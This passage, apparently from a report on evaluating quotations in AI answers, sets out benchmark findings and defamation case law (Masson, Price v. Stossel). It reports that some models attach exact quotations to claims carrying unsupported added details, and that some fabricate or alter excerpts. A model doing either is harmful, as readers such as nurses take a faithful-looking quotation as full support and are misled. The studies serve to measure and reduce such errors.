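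Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065 citations, of which 99.5% matched exactly and the rest matched after normalisation. All 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, produced 783, of which only 69.0% passed: 44.8% matched exactly, 23.9% after normalisation and 0.3% with an ellipsis. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 45% or 69% for the same answers, so a figure for verbatim quotation means little without the matching rules.

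Zhang and colleagues then put every claim through what they call a claim funnel. To stay in, a claim must first have a citation, then have at least one verbatim quotation, and finally be supported by those quotations. The last stage tests *claim support*, which is whether a quotation, read alone, backs everything in the sentence it is attached to. A model judge decided this from the question, the claim and the quotations, without seeing the guideline. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims left after each stage.

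| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 |
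| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

The three lowest-ranked models lost many of their claims early, partly because they didn't follow the required format. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, but each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it. When the researchers let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the model's coverage rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

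Claude Opus 5, by contrast, attached verbatim quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it said a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation was accurate and covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention when to start. Opus 5 had added unsupported details like this in 347 of the 401 claims that its quotations didn't fully support. In another 40, it had made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. The judge found no Opus 5 quotation that contradicted its claim.

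The 37.1% figure varies with the run and the prompt. It comes from the first of three runs, and the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The instructions also asked for a "SHORT" passage, which makes it hard to support a long claim, and more than half of Opus 5's cited claims ran to 35 words or more. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, Opus 5's figure rose to 54.0%. But GPT-5.4's rose too, to 88.2%, and GPT-5.4 had done better than Opus 5 on claims of similar length. The difference between the two models seems real, though its size depends on the prompt.

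Opus 5 probably took most of the extra details from the guidelines but didn't quote the passages that contained them. When the researchers had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the passages it found raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. That figure may be somewhat high, because a program confirmed that each new passage was in the source, but nobody checked again that it supported the claim.

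The quotations themselves are still faithful. The aspirin quotation is verbatim, but it supports only part of the claim next to it. A busy nurse who sees an exact quotation will naturally assume that it supports the whole claim, and comparing the quotation with the guideline cannot reveal that it doesn't.

### Sorting the quotations that don't match

When a quotation fails an exact match, an evaluator needs to know whether the model changed a dash or made up the sentence. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, sorted such failures in answers to veterinary questions. They gave six models 67 questions based on real ones from a veterinary service, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to back each claim with excerpts and give the line numbers. The average answer contained more than 30 excerpts, making the task longer than the one in the Johns Hopkins study.

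The program first looked for each excerpt word for word on the cited lines. It then allowed ellipses and matches elsewhere in the article. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the rest into excerpts that differed only in formatting, faithful paraphrases, and "hallucinations", which the tested model had fabricated in whole or in part. The table shows the results as percentages of each model's excerpts. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's cumulative figures.

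| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact or with ellipses, anywhere | Formatting only | Paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 96.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 90.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 95.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

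DeepSeek V3.2 fabricated wording in only about 2% of its excerpts, although more than a quarter of them failed the exact-match check. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on that check came from ellipses. The Johns Hopkins study also tested GPT-5.4 and found that 94.3% of its citations matched exactly, compared with 80.2% here. When the check allows for ellipses and formatting, the rate is about 97% in both studies. Mistral Small 4 is the only model of the six with a serious fabrication problem.

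Kartáč and colleagues checked the model's sorting by hand on 100 excerpts and found that it had put 89 in the right group. Most of its mistakes were formatting differences or fabrications that it had labelled as paraphrases, so the figures in the paraphrase column are probably a little too high.

The grouping also has no proper place for the drug sentence without "no". It would have to count as a hallucination, alongside sentences that a model made up, because it is neither a formatting difference nor a faithful paraphrase. These are different faults for a developer, since a model that invents sentences may not be using the source at all, while a model that drops a word has found the right passage and copied it badly. A separate group for altered quotations would distinguish the two.

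The researchers' method, VetScore, is mainly meant to test whether excerpts support the claims they are attached to. Veterinary students and practitioners judged 4,068 claims whose excerpts the program had found verbatim in the source, and decided that the excerpts failed to support almost half of them. This agrees with the Johns Hopkins result, but in a different field and with people doing the judging.

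VetScore also weights each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong, on a scale from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The score for a piece of text is

S = Σ *w*ᵖ*v* / Σ *w*ᵖ

where *w* is a claim's harm rating, *v* is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if they don't, and *p* is 2.426. The researchers chose that exponent so that, if every rating were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. Suppose an answer gives an unsupported drug dose, rated 5, and a supported detail about the size of a study, rated 2. A simple count would give the answer 50%, but VetScore gives it about 10%. That seems much closer to how a vet would see it.

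### Quoting from memory

In both of these studies, the models had the source in their prompts. Without it, they are more likely to come close to the wording than to reproduce it exactly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models reproduce passages from their training data. They gave a model 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the real text. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its edit distance from the original was at most five tokens, or a similarity of at least 0.9.

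A chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, so the researchers wanted the probability of a near-verbatim continuation, not just a single output. The probability of one exact continuation is easy to compute, but there are too many near-verbatim ones to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by no more than two substituted tokens. Estimating the probability by sampling outputs is also slow, since a reliable estimate could take about 100,000 attempts for passages that a model rarely reproduces.

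Cooper and colleagues instead used a version of *beam search*, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, their program extends each of its 20 most probable partial continuations with the 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five edits of the original. The total can underestimate the probability of a near-verbatim continuation, because the search may miss some, but it cannot overestimate it. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

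Llama 1, an early Meta model, had a 14% chance of reproducing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly and at least a 72% chance of producing text within five edits of it. If the model had always picked the most likely token, it would have got the passage slightly wrong.

The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of reproducing it. By that standard, the largest version of Llama 2 could reproduce 4,324 sequences from the novel nearly verbatim. A test for exact copies would have missed 1,606 of these. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers are weak evidence of what current models remember. The more recent OLMo 2, whose training data is public, shows a similar gap. Its largest version could reproduce 2.57% of a sample of Wikipedia passages nearly verbatim and 1.42% exactly. The rates were close to zero for Wikipedia text written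 after its training, which suggests that the method detects memorization rather than lucky guesses.

Many of the near misses are trivial, typically involving spelling, punctuation or a space next to a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some may come from training on several editions of the same book. Normalising both texts first would turn some of these near misses into exact matches.

A tolerance of five tokens makes sense for a study that measures risks to copyright and privacy. A novelist has much the same complaint whether a model reproduces her book perfectly or with a few words changed. But the tolerance is far too generous for quotations, since five tokens are enough to remove a "no" or change a date. The test also supplies the preceding 50 tokens, which someone who asks what Fitzgerald wrote about Gatsby's smile doesn't usually do, so a model will probably quote less accurately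 on request than it did in the test.

### Audits of news assistants

The best evidence on quotations in AI answers about the news comes from journalists who checked the answers by hand. Nieman Lab reported that in the BBC's first study, published in early 2025, BBC journalists found that 13% of the quotations AI assistants took from BBC articles were either altered or missing from the cited article.

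The larger EBU and BBC audit that October found quotation errors in 12% of the answers that contained quotations. An answer with several quotations is more likely to contain a bad one. If a typical answer had three, and errors occurred independently, only about 4% of the individual quotations would be wrong. The later audit also covered 18 countries and 14 languages, and counted only errors that the journalists considered significant.

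The assistants seem to have improved overall. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in the first BBC study to 37% in the second. These figures cover every kind of problem, so quotations may have improved more or less than the rest. Across all the broadcasters in the October audit, 45% of answers had a significant problem. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* lists poor sourcing as the most common, affecting 31% of answers.

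Journalists can catch errors a program would miss, such as a quotation given to the wrong minister. But they are slow, and both sets of results describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025 or earlier, before the move to newer models. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the researchers are looking for ways to continue the audit on a rolling basis. A program could then compare every quotation with the cited article, leaving journalists to judge the ones that don't match. Counting individual quotations as well as answers would also let the researchers tell whether the assistants are getting better at quoting.

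## Deciding whether changed words change the meaning

A program can list the words that differ between a quotation and its source, but someone still has to decide whether the differences change the speaker's meaning. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* is the most useful case to study because several courts and two juries considered the same few passages and often disagreed about them.

### Malcolm's interviews

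Jeffrey Masson was a professor of Sanskrit in Toronto before he qualified as a psychoanalyst in 1978. In 1980 Kurt Eissler and Sigmund Freud's daughter Anna hired him as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in London. Masson came to believe that Freud had abandoned his early "seduction theory" to further his career and placate his colleagues. The theory traced certain mental illnesses to sexual abuse in childhood. Masson set out his own theories in a lecture in New Haven in 1981, and the Archives' board fired him soon afterwards.

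Janet Malcolm approached Masson in 1982 and recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him. The New Yorker published her two-part profile in December 1983, and Knopf then published it as a book. When Masson complained in a letter to the New York Times Book Review that the book was distorted, Malcolm replied that she had quoted him "almost word for word" and changed only his syntax. She offered to play the tapes to the editors whenever they had "40 or 50 short hours to spare".

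The tapes partly supported Malcolm, and Masson dropped several complaints after the recordings showed that he had said much the same thing as she printed. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, he was relying on six passages, none of which appears on the tapes as Malcolm printed it. She said that some of their conversations took place while they were walking or driving, or while her recorder was broken, and that she had typed up her handwritten notes and thrown away the originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes. Because Malcolm and her publishers had asked for summary judgment, the judges had to assume he was telling the truth except where the tapes contradicted him.

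### The rational interpretation test

The federal trial court dismissed Masson's claim in 1987, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Masson v. the New Yorker Magazine, Inc*, Judge Alarcon (1989) assumed that Malcolm had altered the quotations on purpose but still found no actual malice. He held that a writer could alter a quotation if the new wording kept the substance of a clear remark or was a "rational interpretation" of an ambiguous one.

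The phrase comes from *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971). Time magazine had described a case of police brutality from a government commission's report without mentioning that it was only an allegation. The Supreme Court excused the omission because the report "bristled with ambiguities" and Time had chosen one of several rational ways to read it. Another appeals court later applied the idea to a word in quotation marks. The mayor of Elizabeth, New Jersey, had talked in English about litter and recent immigrants, and a Spanish-language newspaper quoted him in a headline as calling Hispanics "cerdos", or pigs. The judges accepted this as a fair, if inadequate, translation of "litterbug", which has no exact equivalent in Spanish.

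Alarcon applied the test generously. Malcolm had quoted Masson as planning to make Anna Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun". Alarcon found this consistent with Masson's way of life, partly because Masson, in talking to Malcolm, had put the number of his sexual partners before his career in analysis at more than 1,000.

Judge Alex Kozinski argued in dissent that the majority's logic would let reporters attribute any other boast to someone who had made one boastful remark. He thought the majority had confused two kinds of ambiguity. Masson's meaning may sometimes have been unclear, but his words were on tape. Unlike the Spanish newspaper, which had to choose a word in translation, a writer who quotes an English speaker in English has nothing to interpret.

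Kozinski would have asked five questions in order:

1. Do the words purport to be verbatim?
2. Are they inaccurate?
3. Is the inaccuracy material?
4. Is it defamatory?
5. Did the writer make the change deliberately or recklessly?

If the answer to any of these questions was clearly no, the writer would win. The first three are also a sensible way to check a model's quotation, while the last two matter only for liability.

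Alarcon and Kozinski disagreed about the passage in which Masson calls himself "an intellectual gigolo". Kozinski had read it as a confession of professional dishonesty. Alarcon replied, correctly, that Masson is describing how Eissler and Anna Freud saw him. Alarcon also argued that the phrase did little extra harm beside the bombastic things Masson had really said, but Kozinski noted that the most bombastic quotations in the article were the ones Masson denied.

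### Why the Supreme Court rejected both rules

Justice Kennedy agreed with Alarcon that a quotation can depart from the speaker's exact words if it keeps their substance, but he rejected the other half of the test, which accepted any rational interpretation of what the speaker said. Writers need some freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, as Time had done, but a writer who uses quotation marks in the ordinary way is telling readers that the words are the speaker's. Under the rational interpretation standard, Kennedy wrote, journalists could put statements in people's mouths without fear of liability. Readers could not tell a subject's statements from the author's interpretation, and public figures would become wary of talking to the press.

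Masson argued for the opposite rule, under which writers may correct grammar and syntax, but knowingly publishing a quotation with any other change is a knowing falsehood. Kennedy rejected this too, because a reporter who works from notes has to reconstruct sentences and knows that some of the words are not the speaker's. Even a reporter with a tape has to add punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible. If a speaker obviously says one name when they mean another, correcting it preserves the meaning.

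Kennedy also doubted that courts could separate tidying from other changes without asking what the words convey to a reasonable reader. This is his most persuasive argument. Changing "can't" to "cannot" and changing "may help" to "helps" are both tiny edits, and only their effect on meaning explains why the second is worse.

Kennedy therefore held that a deliberately altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". He based this on the ordinary rule of substantial truth, which treats a statement as false only if it would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" than the truth. By this rule, a change to a quotation is material if someone reading the printed version would get an importantly different idea of what the speaker thinks, did or is like than someone reading what the speaker really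 said.

A quotation's meaning includes anything conveyed by "the manner or fact of expression", so a writer can change it just by making a modest person sound vain.

### The six passages

Kennedy then compared each passage with the tapes to decide whether a reasonable jury could find a material difference. He sent five of the six to trial without deciding whether Malcolm had misquoted or defamed Masson.

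Kennedy kept one passage from the jury. In print, Masson says he changed his middle name to Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape, he explained that his grandfather had dropped the name in France to hide his Jewishness. Masson took it back as his surname because he "just liked it" and it was "a return to the roots", then moved it to the middle after his wife objected that nobody could pronounce or spell it. Kennedy found the difference immaterial because Malcolm had conveyed the gist, that Masson had taken his family's abandoned name as a middle name.

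The ruling makes sense for libel, because saying that someone liked the sound of a name does little harm to their reputation. But the quotation is a poor guide to Masson's reasons. Although "It sounded better" is a fair version of "just liked it", it leaves out the more serious reason, and a reader would not guess that the name change had anything to do with his family's Jewish past.

Malcolm quotes Masson as saying that Eissler and Anna Freud enjoyed his company in private but would not be seen with him: "I was like an intellectual gigolo". On tape, he said they considered him "a private asset but a public liability" and "much too junior" to appear with in public. The lower courts thought this amounted to the same thing. Kennedy adopted Kozinski's reading, that an intellectual gigolo is someone who "forsakes intellectual integrity in exchange for pecuniary or other gain". That is a fault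 of character, whereas being too junior is a matter of rank, which may change with time. Kennedy agreed with Alarcon that the passage reports the opinion of Masson's colleagues, but pointed out that admitting two respected colleagues thought this of him could be just as damaging.

Masson had ended his New Haven lecture with a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis. In print, Malcolm quotes him as calling it "totally gratuitous", something he "tacked on at the last minute", and adding, "I don't know why I put it in." On tape, he admitted that it was "possibly" a gratuitously offensive way to end the paper, but when Malcolm asked how he had come to put it in, he answered that it was true and that he really believed it. Kennedy found a material difference that could hurt a scholar's reputation. Alarcon had found no material difference, and had noted that Masson also said on tape that he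 did "not know why psychoanalysis is sterile today". That is weak support for the quotation, because Masson was puzzled by the state of his profession, not by his own reasons for criticising it.

In print, Masson predicts that when his book becomes a bestseller, analysts will crawl back and say that "after Freud, he's the greatest analyst who ever lived". No tape contains this. Masson did say that he stood alone against the profession and that "analysis stands or falls with me now". When Malcolm told him that this was grandiose, he answered that "it's got nothing to do with me" and that his discoveries were what mattered. Malcolm ended the printed passage with the line about analysis standing or falling but left out his answer. Kennedy found neither the substance of the quotation nor its "arrogant and unprofessional tone" on the tapes. Kennedy did not discuss Masson's prediction on tape that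 no analyst in the country would say a single word in favour of the book, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that they would beg him to return.

**"He had the wrong man."** Masson recounts how Eissler, after the firing, urged him to keep quiet. In print, Masson asks why he should, Eissler answers, "Because it is the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." On tape, Eissler also told him that he would "save face" and that the Archives might bring him back in a few years if he accepted its judgment quietly. By Kozinski's count, Malcolm cut 33 of the 40 words in that sentence. The shortened version makes Masson seem to admit that he is not honourable, whereas on tape he seems to be refusing a bribe. Alarcon had found the comment ambiguous, and it is, since "the wrong man" could refer to any of Eissler's reasons. But readers of the printed version can't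 see the ambiguity, because it leaves out the other reasons. Kennedy held that a jury could find the difference material.

Masson had hoped to live in Anna Freud's house after her death. Malcolm quotes him as saying he would have made it a home for scholars, but also "a place of sex, women, fun". At the corresponding point on the tape, he called the house "an incredible storehouse" and Freud's library "priceless". Earlier in the interview, he had said that he and a London analyst would hold great parties at the house and "pass women on to each other". Kennedy called this passage a closer question. He left it to the jury because the remark about women may not have referred to the house, and because the taped comments, taken together, did not clearly mean the same thing as the printed one.

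According to Kozinski, Malcolm first typed in her draft that there would have been "parties and laughter and fun", which is fairly close to the tape. She then crossed the sentence out and wrote the published version above it by hand.

### Kinds of change

The five passages that went to trial show several ways a quotation can change a speaker's meaning. The examples in the table are made up, but a model could easily make the same changes.

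| Kind of change | In *Masson* | What a speaker said | What a model might quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New self-description | "Intellectual gigolo" | "They thought I was too inexperienced." | "They saw me as a token hire." |
| Reversed reason | "I don't know why I put it in" | "I voted no because it costs too much." | "I'm not sure why I voted no." |
| Added tone | "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | "Our results contradict the earlier study." | "Our results demolish the earlier study." |
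| Deleted motive | "He had the wrong man" | "I refused the money because they wanted my silence." | "I refused the money." |
| Remark moved to another subject | "Sex, women, fun" | Of her holiday: "I want to have fun." Of her new job: "I want to learn." | Of her new job: "I want to learn and have fun." |

Counting changed words would not have sorted Malcolm's quotations correctly. The three-word phrases "just liked it" and "it sounded better" have an edit distance of three words, and so a similarity of zero, yet this was the only change Kennedy considered immaterial. The exchange about the wrong man consists almost entirely of words Masson spoke, but Kennedy considered its changes material.

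Adding tone is perhaps the easiest of these changes to miss, because the reworded sentence can report the same facts. Kozinski discussed a good example that was no longer in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that Freud's later theory was "the product of moral cowardice". On tape, Masson had called Freud a "great and remarkable thinker" who "didn't have the courage to stick with things that he knew were true". Kozinski conceded that the two versions say generally the same thing, but he considered the change material because "moral cowardice" is arguably stronger and Malcolm had left out the praise. Kennedy's attention to manner supports Kozinski's view. Readers of the printed version would think Masson despised Freud, whereas on tape he sounds disappointed in someone he admires.

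Small changes can also add up. Kozinski thought that "it sounded better" was probably harmless on its own, but that the altered quotations together made Masson seem vainer and shallower than he did on tape. An evaluator who looks at one quotation at a time would miss this. A model that makes every speaker slightly blunter might pass each comparison and still misrepresent a debate.

### White's dissent

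Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He reasoned that a writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them. On the facts that the Court had to assume, Malcolm knew that Masson had not spoken the words she quoted. White called that a knowing falsehood "by any definition of the term", whether or not the meaning had changed.

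White answered each of Kennedy's practical points. Reporters who cannot remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks, and reporters with a tape do not have this problem. If a change does not harm the plaintiff's reputation, the plaintiff loses because the quotation is not defamatory. White gave the example of a writer who falsely quotes Masson as saying that he wears contact lenses. A judge would dismiss the claim because nobody thinks less of people who wear contact lenses, and would not need to treat the quotation as accurate.

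Kennedy replied that words and punctuation matter to the law only because they express meaning. Libel law has always overlooked minor inaccuracies, and he saw no reason for a special test of falsity for quotations. He also worried that under the rule Masson proposed, a reporter working from notes could lose First Amendment protection for getting the wording wrong, even if the reporter accurately conveyed the substance of a public figure's damaging remarks about himself.

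White was right about what a writer asserts by using quotation marks, and some publishers hold themselves to his standard. Kozinski quoted an internal bulletin in which the New York Times criticised itself for condensing a repetitive remark by the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon. The newspaper saw "scant difference in meaning, but a larger difference ethically". In *Masson* itself, the disagreement affected only one of the six passages, since White would have let a jury consider them all. But White could call every knowing misquotation false because defamation law would then discard the harmless ones, whereas someone who checks a model's quotations has no later test that does this.

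### Two trials

Five quotations went to trial in San Francisco in May 1993. Malcolm testified that she had combined remarks from interviews days apart, rearranged words and relied on memory for one quotation, according to Burgan's *Masson v. Malcolm et al*. Her lawyer attacked Masson's reliability by showing that he had denied making other remarks that turned out to be on the tapes.

The trial also showed how the disputed words got into The New Yorker, one of the country's most careful magazines. In an order after the verdict, the trial judge, Eugene Lynch, wrote that the magazine's libel lawyer had suggested cutting "sex, women, fun". Gardner Botsford, Malcolm's editor and husband, told the lawyer that the phrase was on tape. Malcolm then told Botsford that it was only in her notes, and he kept it after finding it there. The magazine's fact-checkers had instructions to check the facts inside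 quotations but not the quotations themselves. William Shawn, the editor-in-chief, testified that joining parts of different statements into one quotation was acceptable if it did not distort the speaker's meaning.

The jury found all five quotations false and defamatory. It held Malcolm responsible for only two, because Lynch had told the jurors that they could hold her responsible only if she had also been aware of the defamatory meaning. The jurors could not agree on damages. Lynch entered judgment for the magazine and ordered a new trial of the whole case against Malcolm. In November 1994 a second jury found for Malcolm on every quotation.

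| Quotation | 1993 jury | 1994 jury |
|---|---|---|
| "Sex, women, fun" | False and defamatory, with actual malice | Not proved false |
| "He had the wrong man" | False and defamatory, with actual malice | No actual malice |
| "Intellectual gigolo" | False and defamatory | Not proved false |
| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | False and defamatory | Not proved false |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | False and defamatory | Not defamatory |

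The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* (1994) that the second jury considered two of the five quotations false. These must be the two that are not marked "not proved false" in the table.

The jury could find a quotation "not proved false" without deciding that the printed words meant the same as the taped ones. Masson had to prove both that he had not made the printed statement and that Malcolm had materially changed the meaning of what he did say. Malcolm claimed that Masson had spoken three of the quotations at a breakfast in New York in May 1983. Jurors who believed her, or who were unsure, had to find for her on those quotations without comparing meanings.

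Masson appealed, arguing that when someone invents a quotation outright, there is no original to alter, so the jury should not have to look for a change of meaning. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in 1996. It read Lynch's instruction as calling for a comparison only with words Masson had actually spoken. An evaluator can draw the same distinction and check for changed meaning only when a quotation alters an identifiable passage, not when it is fabricated.

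The litigation had lasted almost twelve years. Burgan writes that Malcolm said "Absolutely not" when someone asked whether she would change the way she worked.

### Later cases

Courts have since had to judge invented quotations based on real ones. The plaintiff in *Levesque v. Doocy* (2009) was Leon Levesque, a school superintendent in Lewiston, Maine, where students had left a ham steak on a cafeteria table near Muslim classmates. According to the law firm Brooks Pierce's *First Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment on Claim against Cable News Network*, an online writer used accurate quotations from the local newspaper to make up new ones, including "These children have got to learn that ham is not a toy". He falsely credited the Associated Press and posted the article under both humour and news. A Fox News producer found it on Google News, and the hosts of a Fox show presented it as fact.

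The First Circuit, the appeals court for much of New England, considered five of the broadcast statements separately. It found one substantially true and dismissed another, about an "anti-ham 'response plan'", as obvious exaggeration. A jury could have found the other three defamatory. But Levesque lost because he could not prove actual malice, even though people on the show had made remarks such as "I hope we're not being duped". A search assistant could similarly repeat an invented quotation by copying it accurately from a page where it was made up.

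In *Air Wisconsin Airlines Corp. v. Hoeper* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whose understanding decides whether a change is material, a question *Masson* had not focused on. William Hoeper, a pilot, was about to lose his job after failing several proficiency tests. During his last chance to pass, in a flight simulator, he tossed his headset, swore and accused the instructor of "railroading the situation". Hoeper belonged to a federal programme that let pilots carry guns in the cockpit. A manager told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) that Hoeper might be armed, that the airline was concerned about his mental stability, and that an "unstable" pilot had lost his job that day. Officers took him off his flight home and searched him.

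A Colorado jury found that the airline had defamed Hoeper, and he won almost $1.2 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. A federal law protects airlines that report threats, except when they knowingly or recklessly make false reports, and the justices agreed that the falsehood must be material. Justice Sonia Sotomayor used the test from *Masson* but explained that the relevant reader or listener depends on the context. In an ordinary libel case, a court considers how a false statement affects someone's reputation in the community. Here, the listener was a security officer, and a false detail mattered only if a reasonable officer would be substantially likely to consider it important in deciding how to respond.

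Sotomayor's example was a caller who tells the TSA, "My adulterous husband is carrying a gun onto a flight." If the husband has been faithful, the word "adulterous" is false and could damage his reputation, but a security officer would not care. For the same reason, it made no difference that the airline had not yet fired Hoeper when the manager made the call, since everyone knew he was about to be fired.

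An evaluator has to make the same choice for a model's quotation. Suppose a model changes "disappointing" to "dismal" when it quotes a report on a drug trial. The change doesn't matter to a nurse who wants to know the dose, but it does matter to the company that makes the drug and to a journalist writing about the researchers' judgment. Evaluators with different readers in mind will disagree about whether such a change is material, even if they agree about what both words mean.

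The decision supports loose description more than loose quotation, because the manager used his own words to describe Hoeper. If he had falsely told the TSA that Hoeper said, "I'm unstable", an officer would have taken it as an admission from a man with access to a gun.

The justices also disagreed about how to apply the test. Six of them saw no material difference, from a security officer's point of view, between saying that Hoeper "blew up" at work and saying that he was unstable. Scalia, writing for the other three, thought that a jury could easily find one. Millions of harmless travellers lose their tempers, he wrote, whereas "mentally unstable" ordinarily suggests someone alarmingly unpredictable. The majority thought that Hoeper's anger, his imminent firing and his possible access to a gun made the choice of words less important. Scalia thought they made it more important, because people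 are more likely to act on a false label when everything else they know makes it believable. That is also a good reason to be strict about plausible misquotations, since few readers would question an angry line attributed to an opposition leader whose party has just lost several members to the government.

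## Checking exact words for missing or misleading context

A quotation can match its source word for word and still misrepresent the speaker. Justice Kennedy noted in *Masson* that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning". He didn't have to decide such a case, though the "wrong man" exchange came close. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit considered a quotation in which every word was right.

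### The preacher's yacht

Frederick Price was a television evangelist who preached the "prosperity gospel", which teaches that believers can claim God's generosity, including in money. In a March 2007 report on wealthy preachers by the ABC news programme 20/20, a member of Price's congregation said she was sure her donations were well spent. The correspondent, John Stossel, then said that her pastor "boasts" about how he lives, and the programme cut to a clip of Price preaching. "I live in a 25-room mansion," he said. "I have my own $6 million yacht." He then listed a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars.

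Price did say all this, but he was speaking as an imaginary rich man whose lack of faith had made him unhappy. He demanded a retraction. Seven weeks after the broadcast, Stossel apologised and told viewers that ABC had used the quote out of context, but Price still sued.

ABC asked the trial court to dismiss the case under a California law meant to stop weak lawsuits over public debate early. It argued only that the clip was not false, and the trial judge agreed. He compared the possessions described in the clip with Price's own, which included a house worth $4.6 million, a Rolls-Royce, an $8,500 watch and the use of a jet owned by his church. The judge found the clip substantially true because Price was about as rich as it suggested. He also accepted the word "boasts" because Price had talked about his own prosperity on other occasions.

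The appeals court reversed that decision because the trial judge had made the wrong comparison, Judge Schroeder (2010) explained in *Price v. Stossel*. If a website calls a candidate a "Dead Beat Dad", a court compares the accusation with the facts about the candidate. But if a broadcaster presents a quotation, a court must compare what the quotation conveys with what the speaker meant when he said it. Price was telling a story about someone else in his sermon, but the clip made him appear to be talking about himself. Schroeder considered this a material change of meaning. She added that Kennedy's remarks about the authority of quotations are particularly relevant to television, where viewers see and hear the speaker say the words.

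She held only that Price could probably prove the clip false, and left open whether ABC had known it was false and whether it had harmed him. She rejected his separate complaint that the report made him look secretive about money, partly because the programme had shown viewers the basis for that criticism, so they could judge whether it was fair. They could not judge the clip this way because they had not heard the rest of the sermon.

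Viewers came away correctly believing that Price was very rich and not shy about it, which gives the trial judge's view some appeal. But they also believed that he had shown off a list of possessions to his congregation, when he was telling them that a man could own all those things and still be miserable.

### True statements, false quotations

Anyone who checks a model's answers can easily repeat the trial judge's mistake. Suppose a health minister says, "My opponents claim that waiting lists have doubled", and a model writes that the minister admitted that "waiting lists have doubled". A word check finds those four words in the speech, and a fact-checker confirms from hospital figures that the lists have doubled. The answer passes both checks, even though the minister was only reporting the opponents' claim.

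Testing whether quotations support a claim doesn't solve this problem. A model judge that sees only the claim and its quotations, as in the Johns Hopkins study, would rate Price's words as full support for the claim that he boasts about his wealth. The claim and the quotation agree because both rest on the same misreading, which only someone with the sermon can detect.

Models that answer from search results are especially likely to make this error. Search software often divides long documents into short passages and gives the model only the ones that match the user's question. A question about Price's wealth would bring up the passage about the mansion and the yacht, but that passage might begin just after the words that introduced the imaginary man. Neither the model nor an evaluator who checked the quotation against the same passage could then tell who was speaking, so evaluators need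 the whole document.

### Four faults

When a quotation uses the source's exact words but still misleads, the model has usually cut a qualifier, used an ellipsis to remove a condition, spliced two passages together, or introduced the quotation in a way that misstates the speaker, their stance or their subject. The examples in the table are made up.

| Fault | In the source | In the model's answer |
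|---|---|---|
| Cut qualifier | "The bridge is safe for cars, but not for lorries." | The inspector said that "the bridge is safe". |
| Ellipsis that removes a condition | "We will reopen the plant if the state pays for repairs, and everyone will get their job back." | The owner promised, "We will reopen the plant … and everyone will get their job back." |
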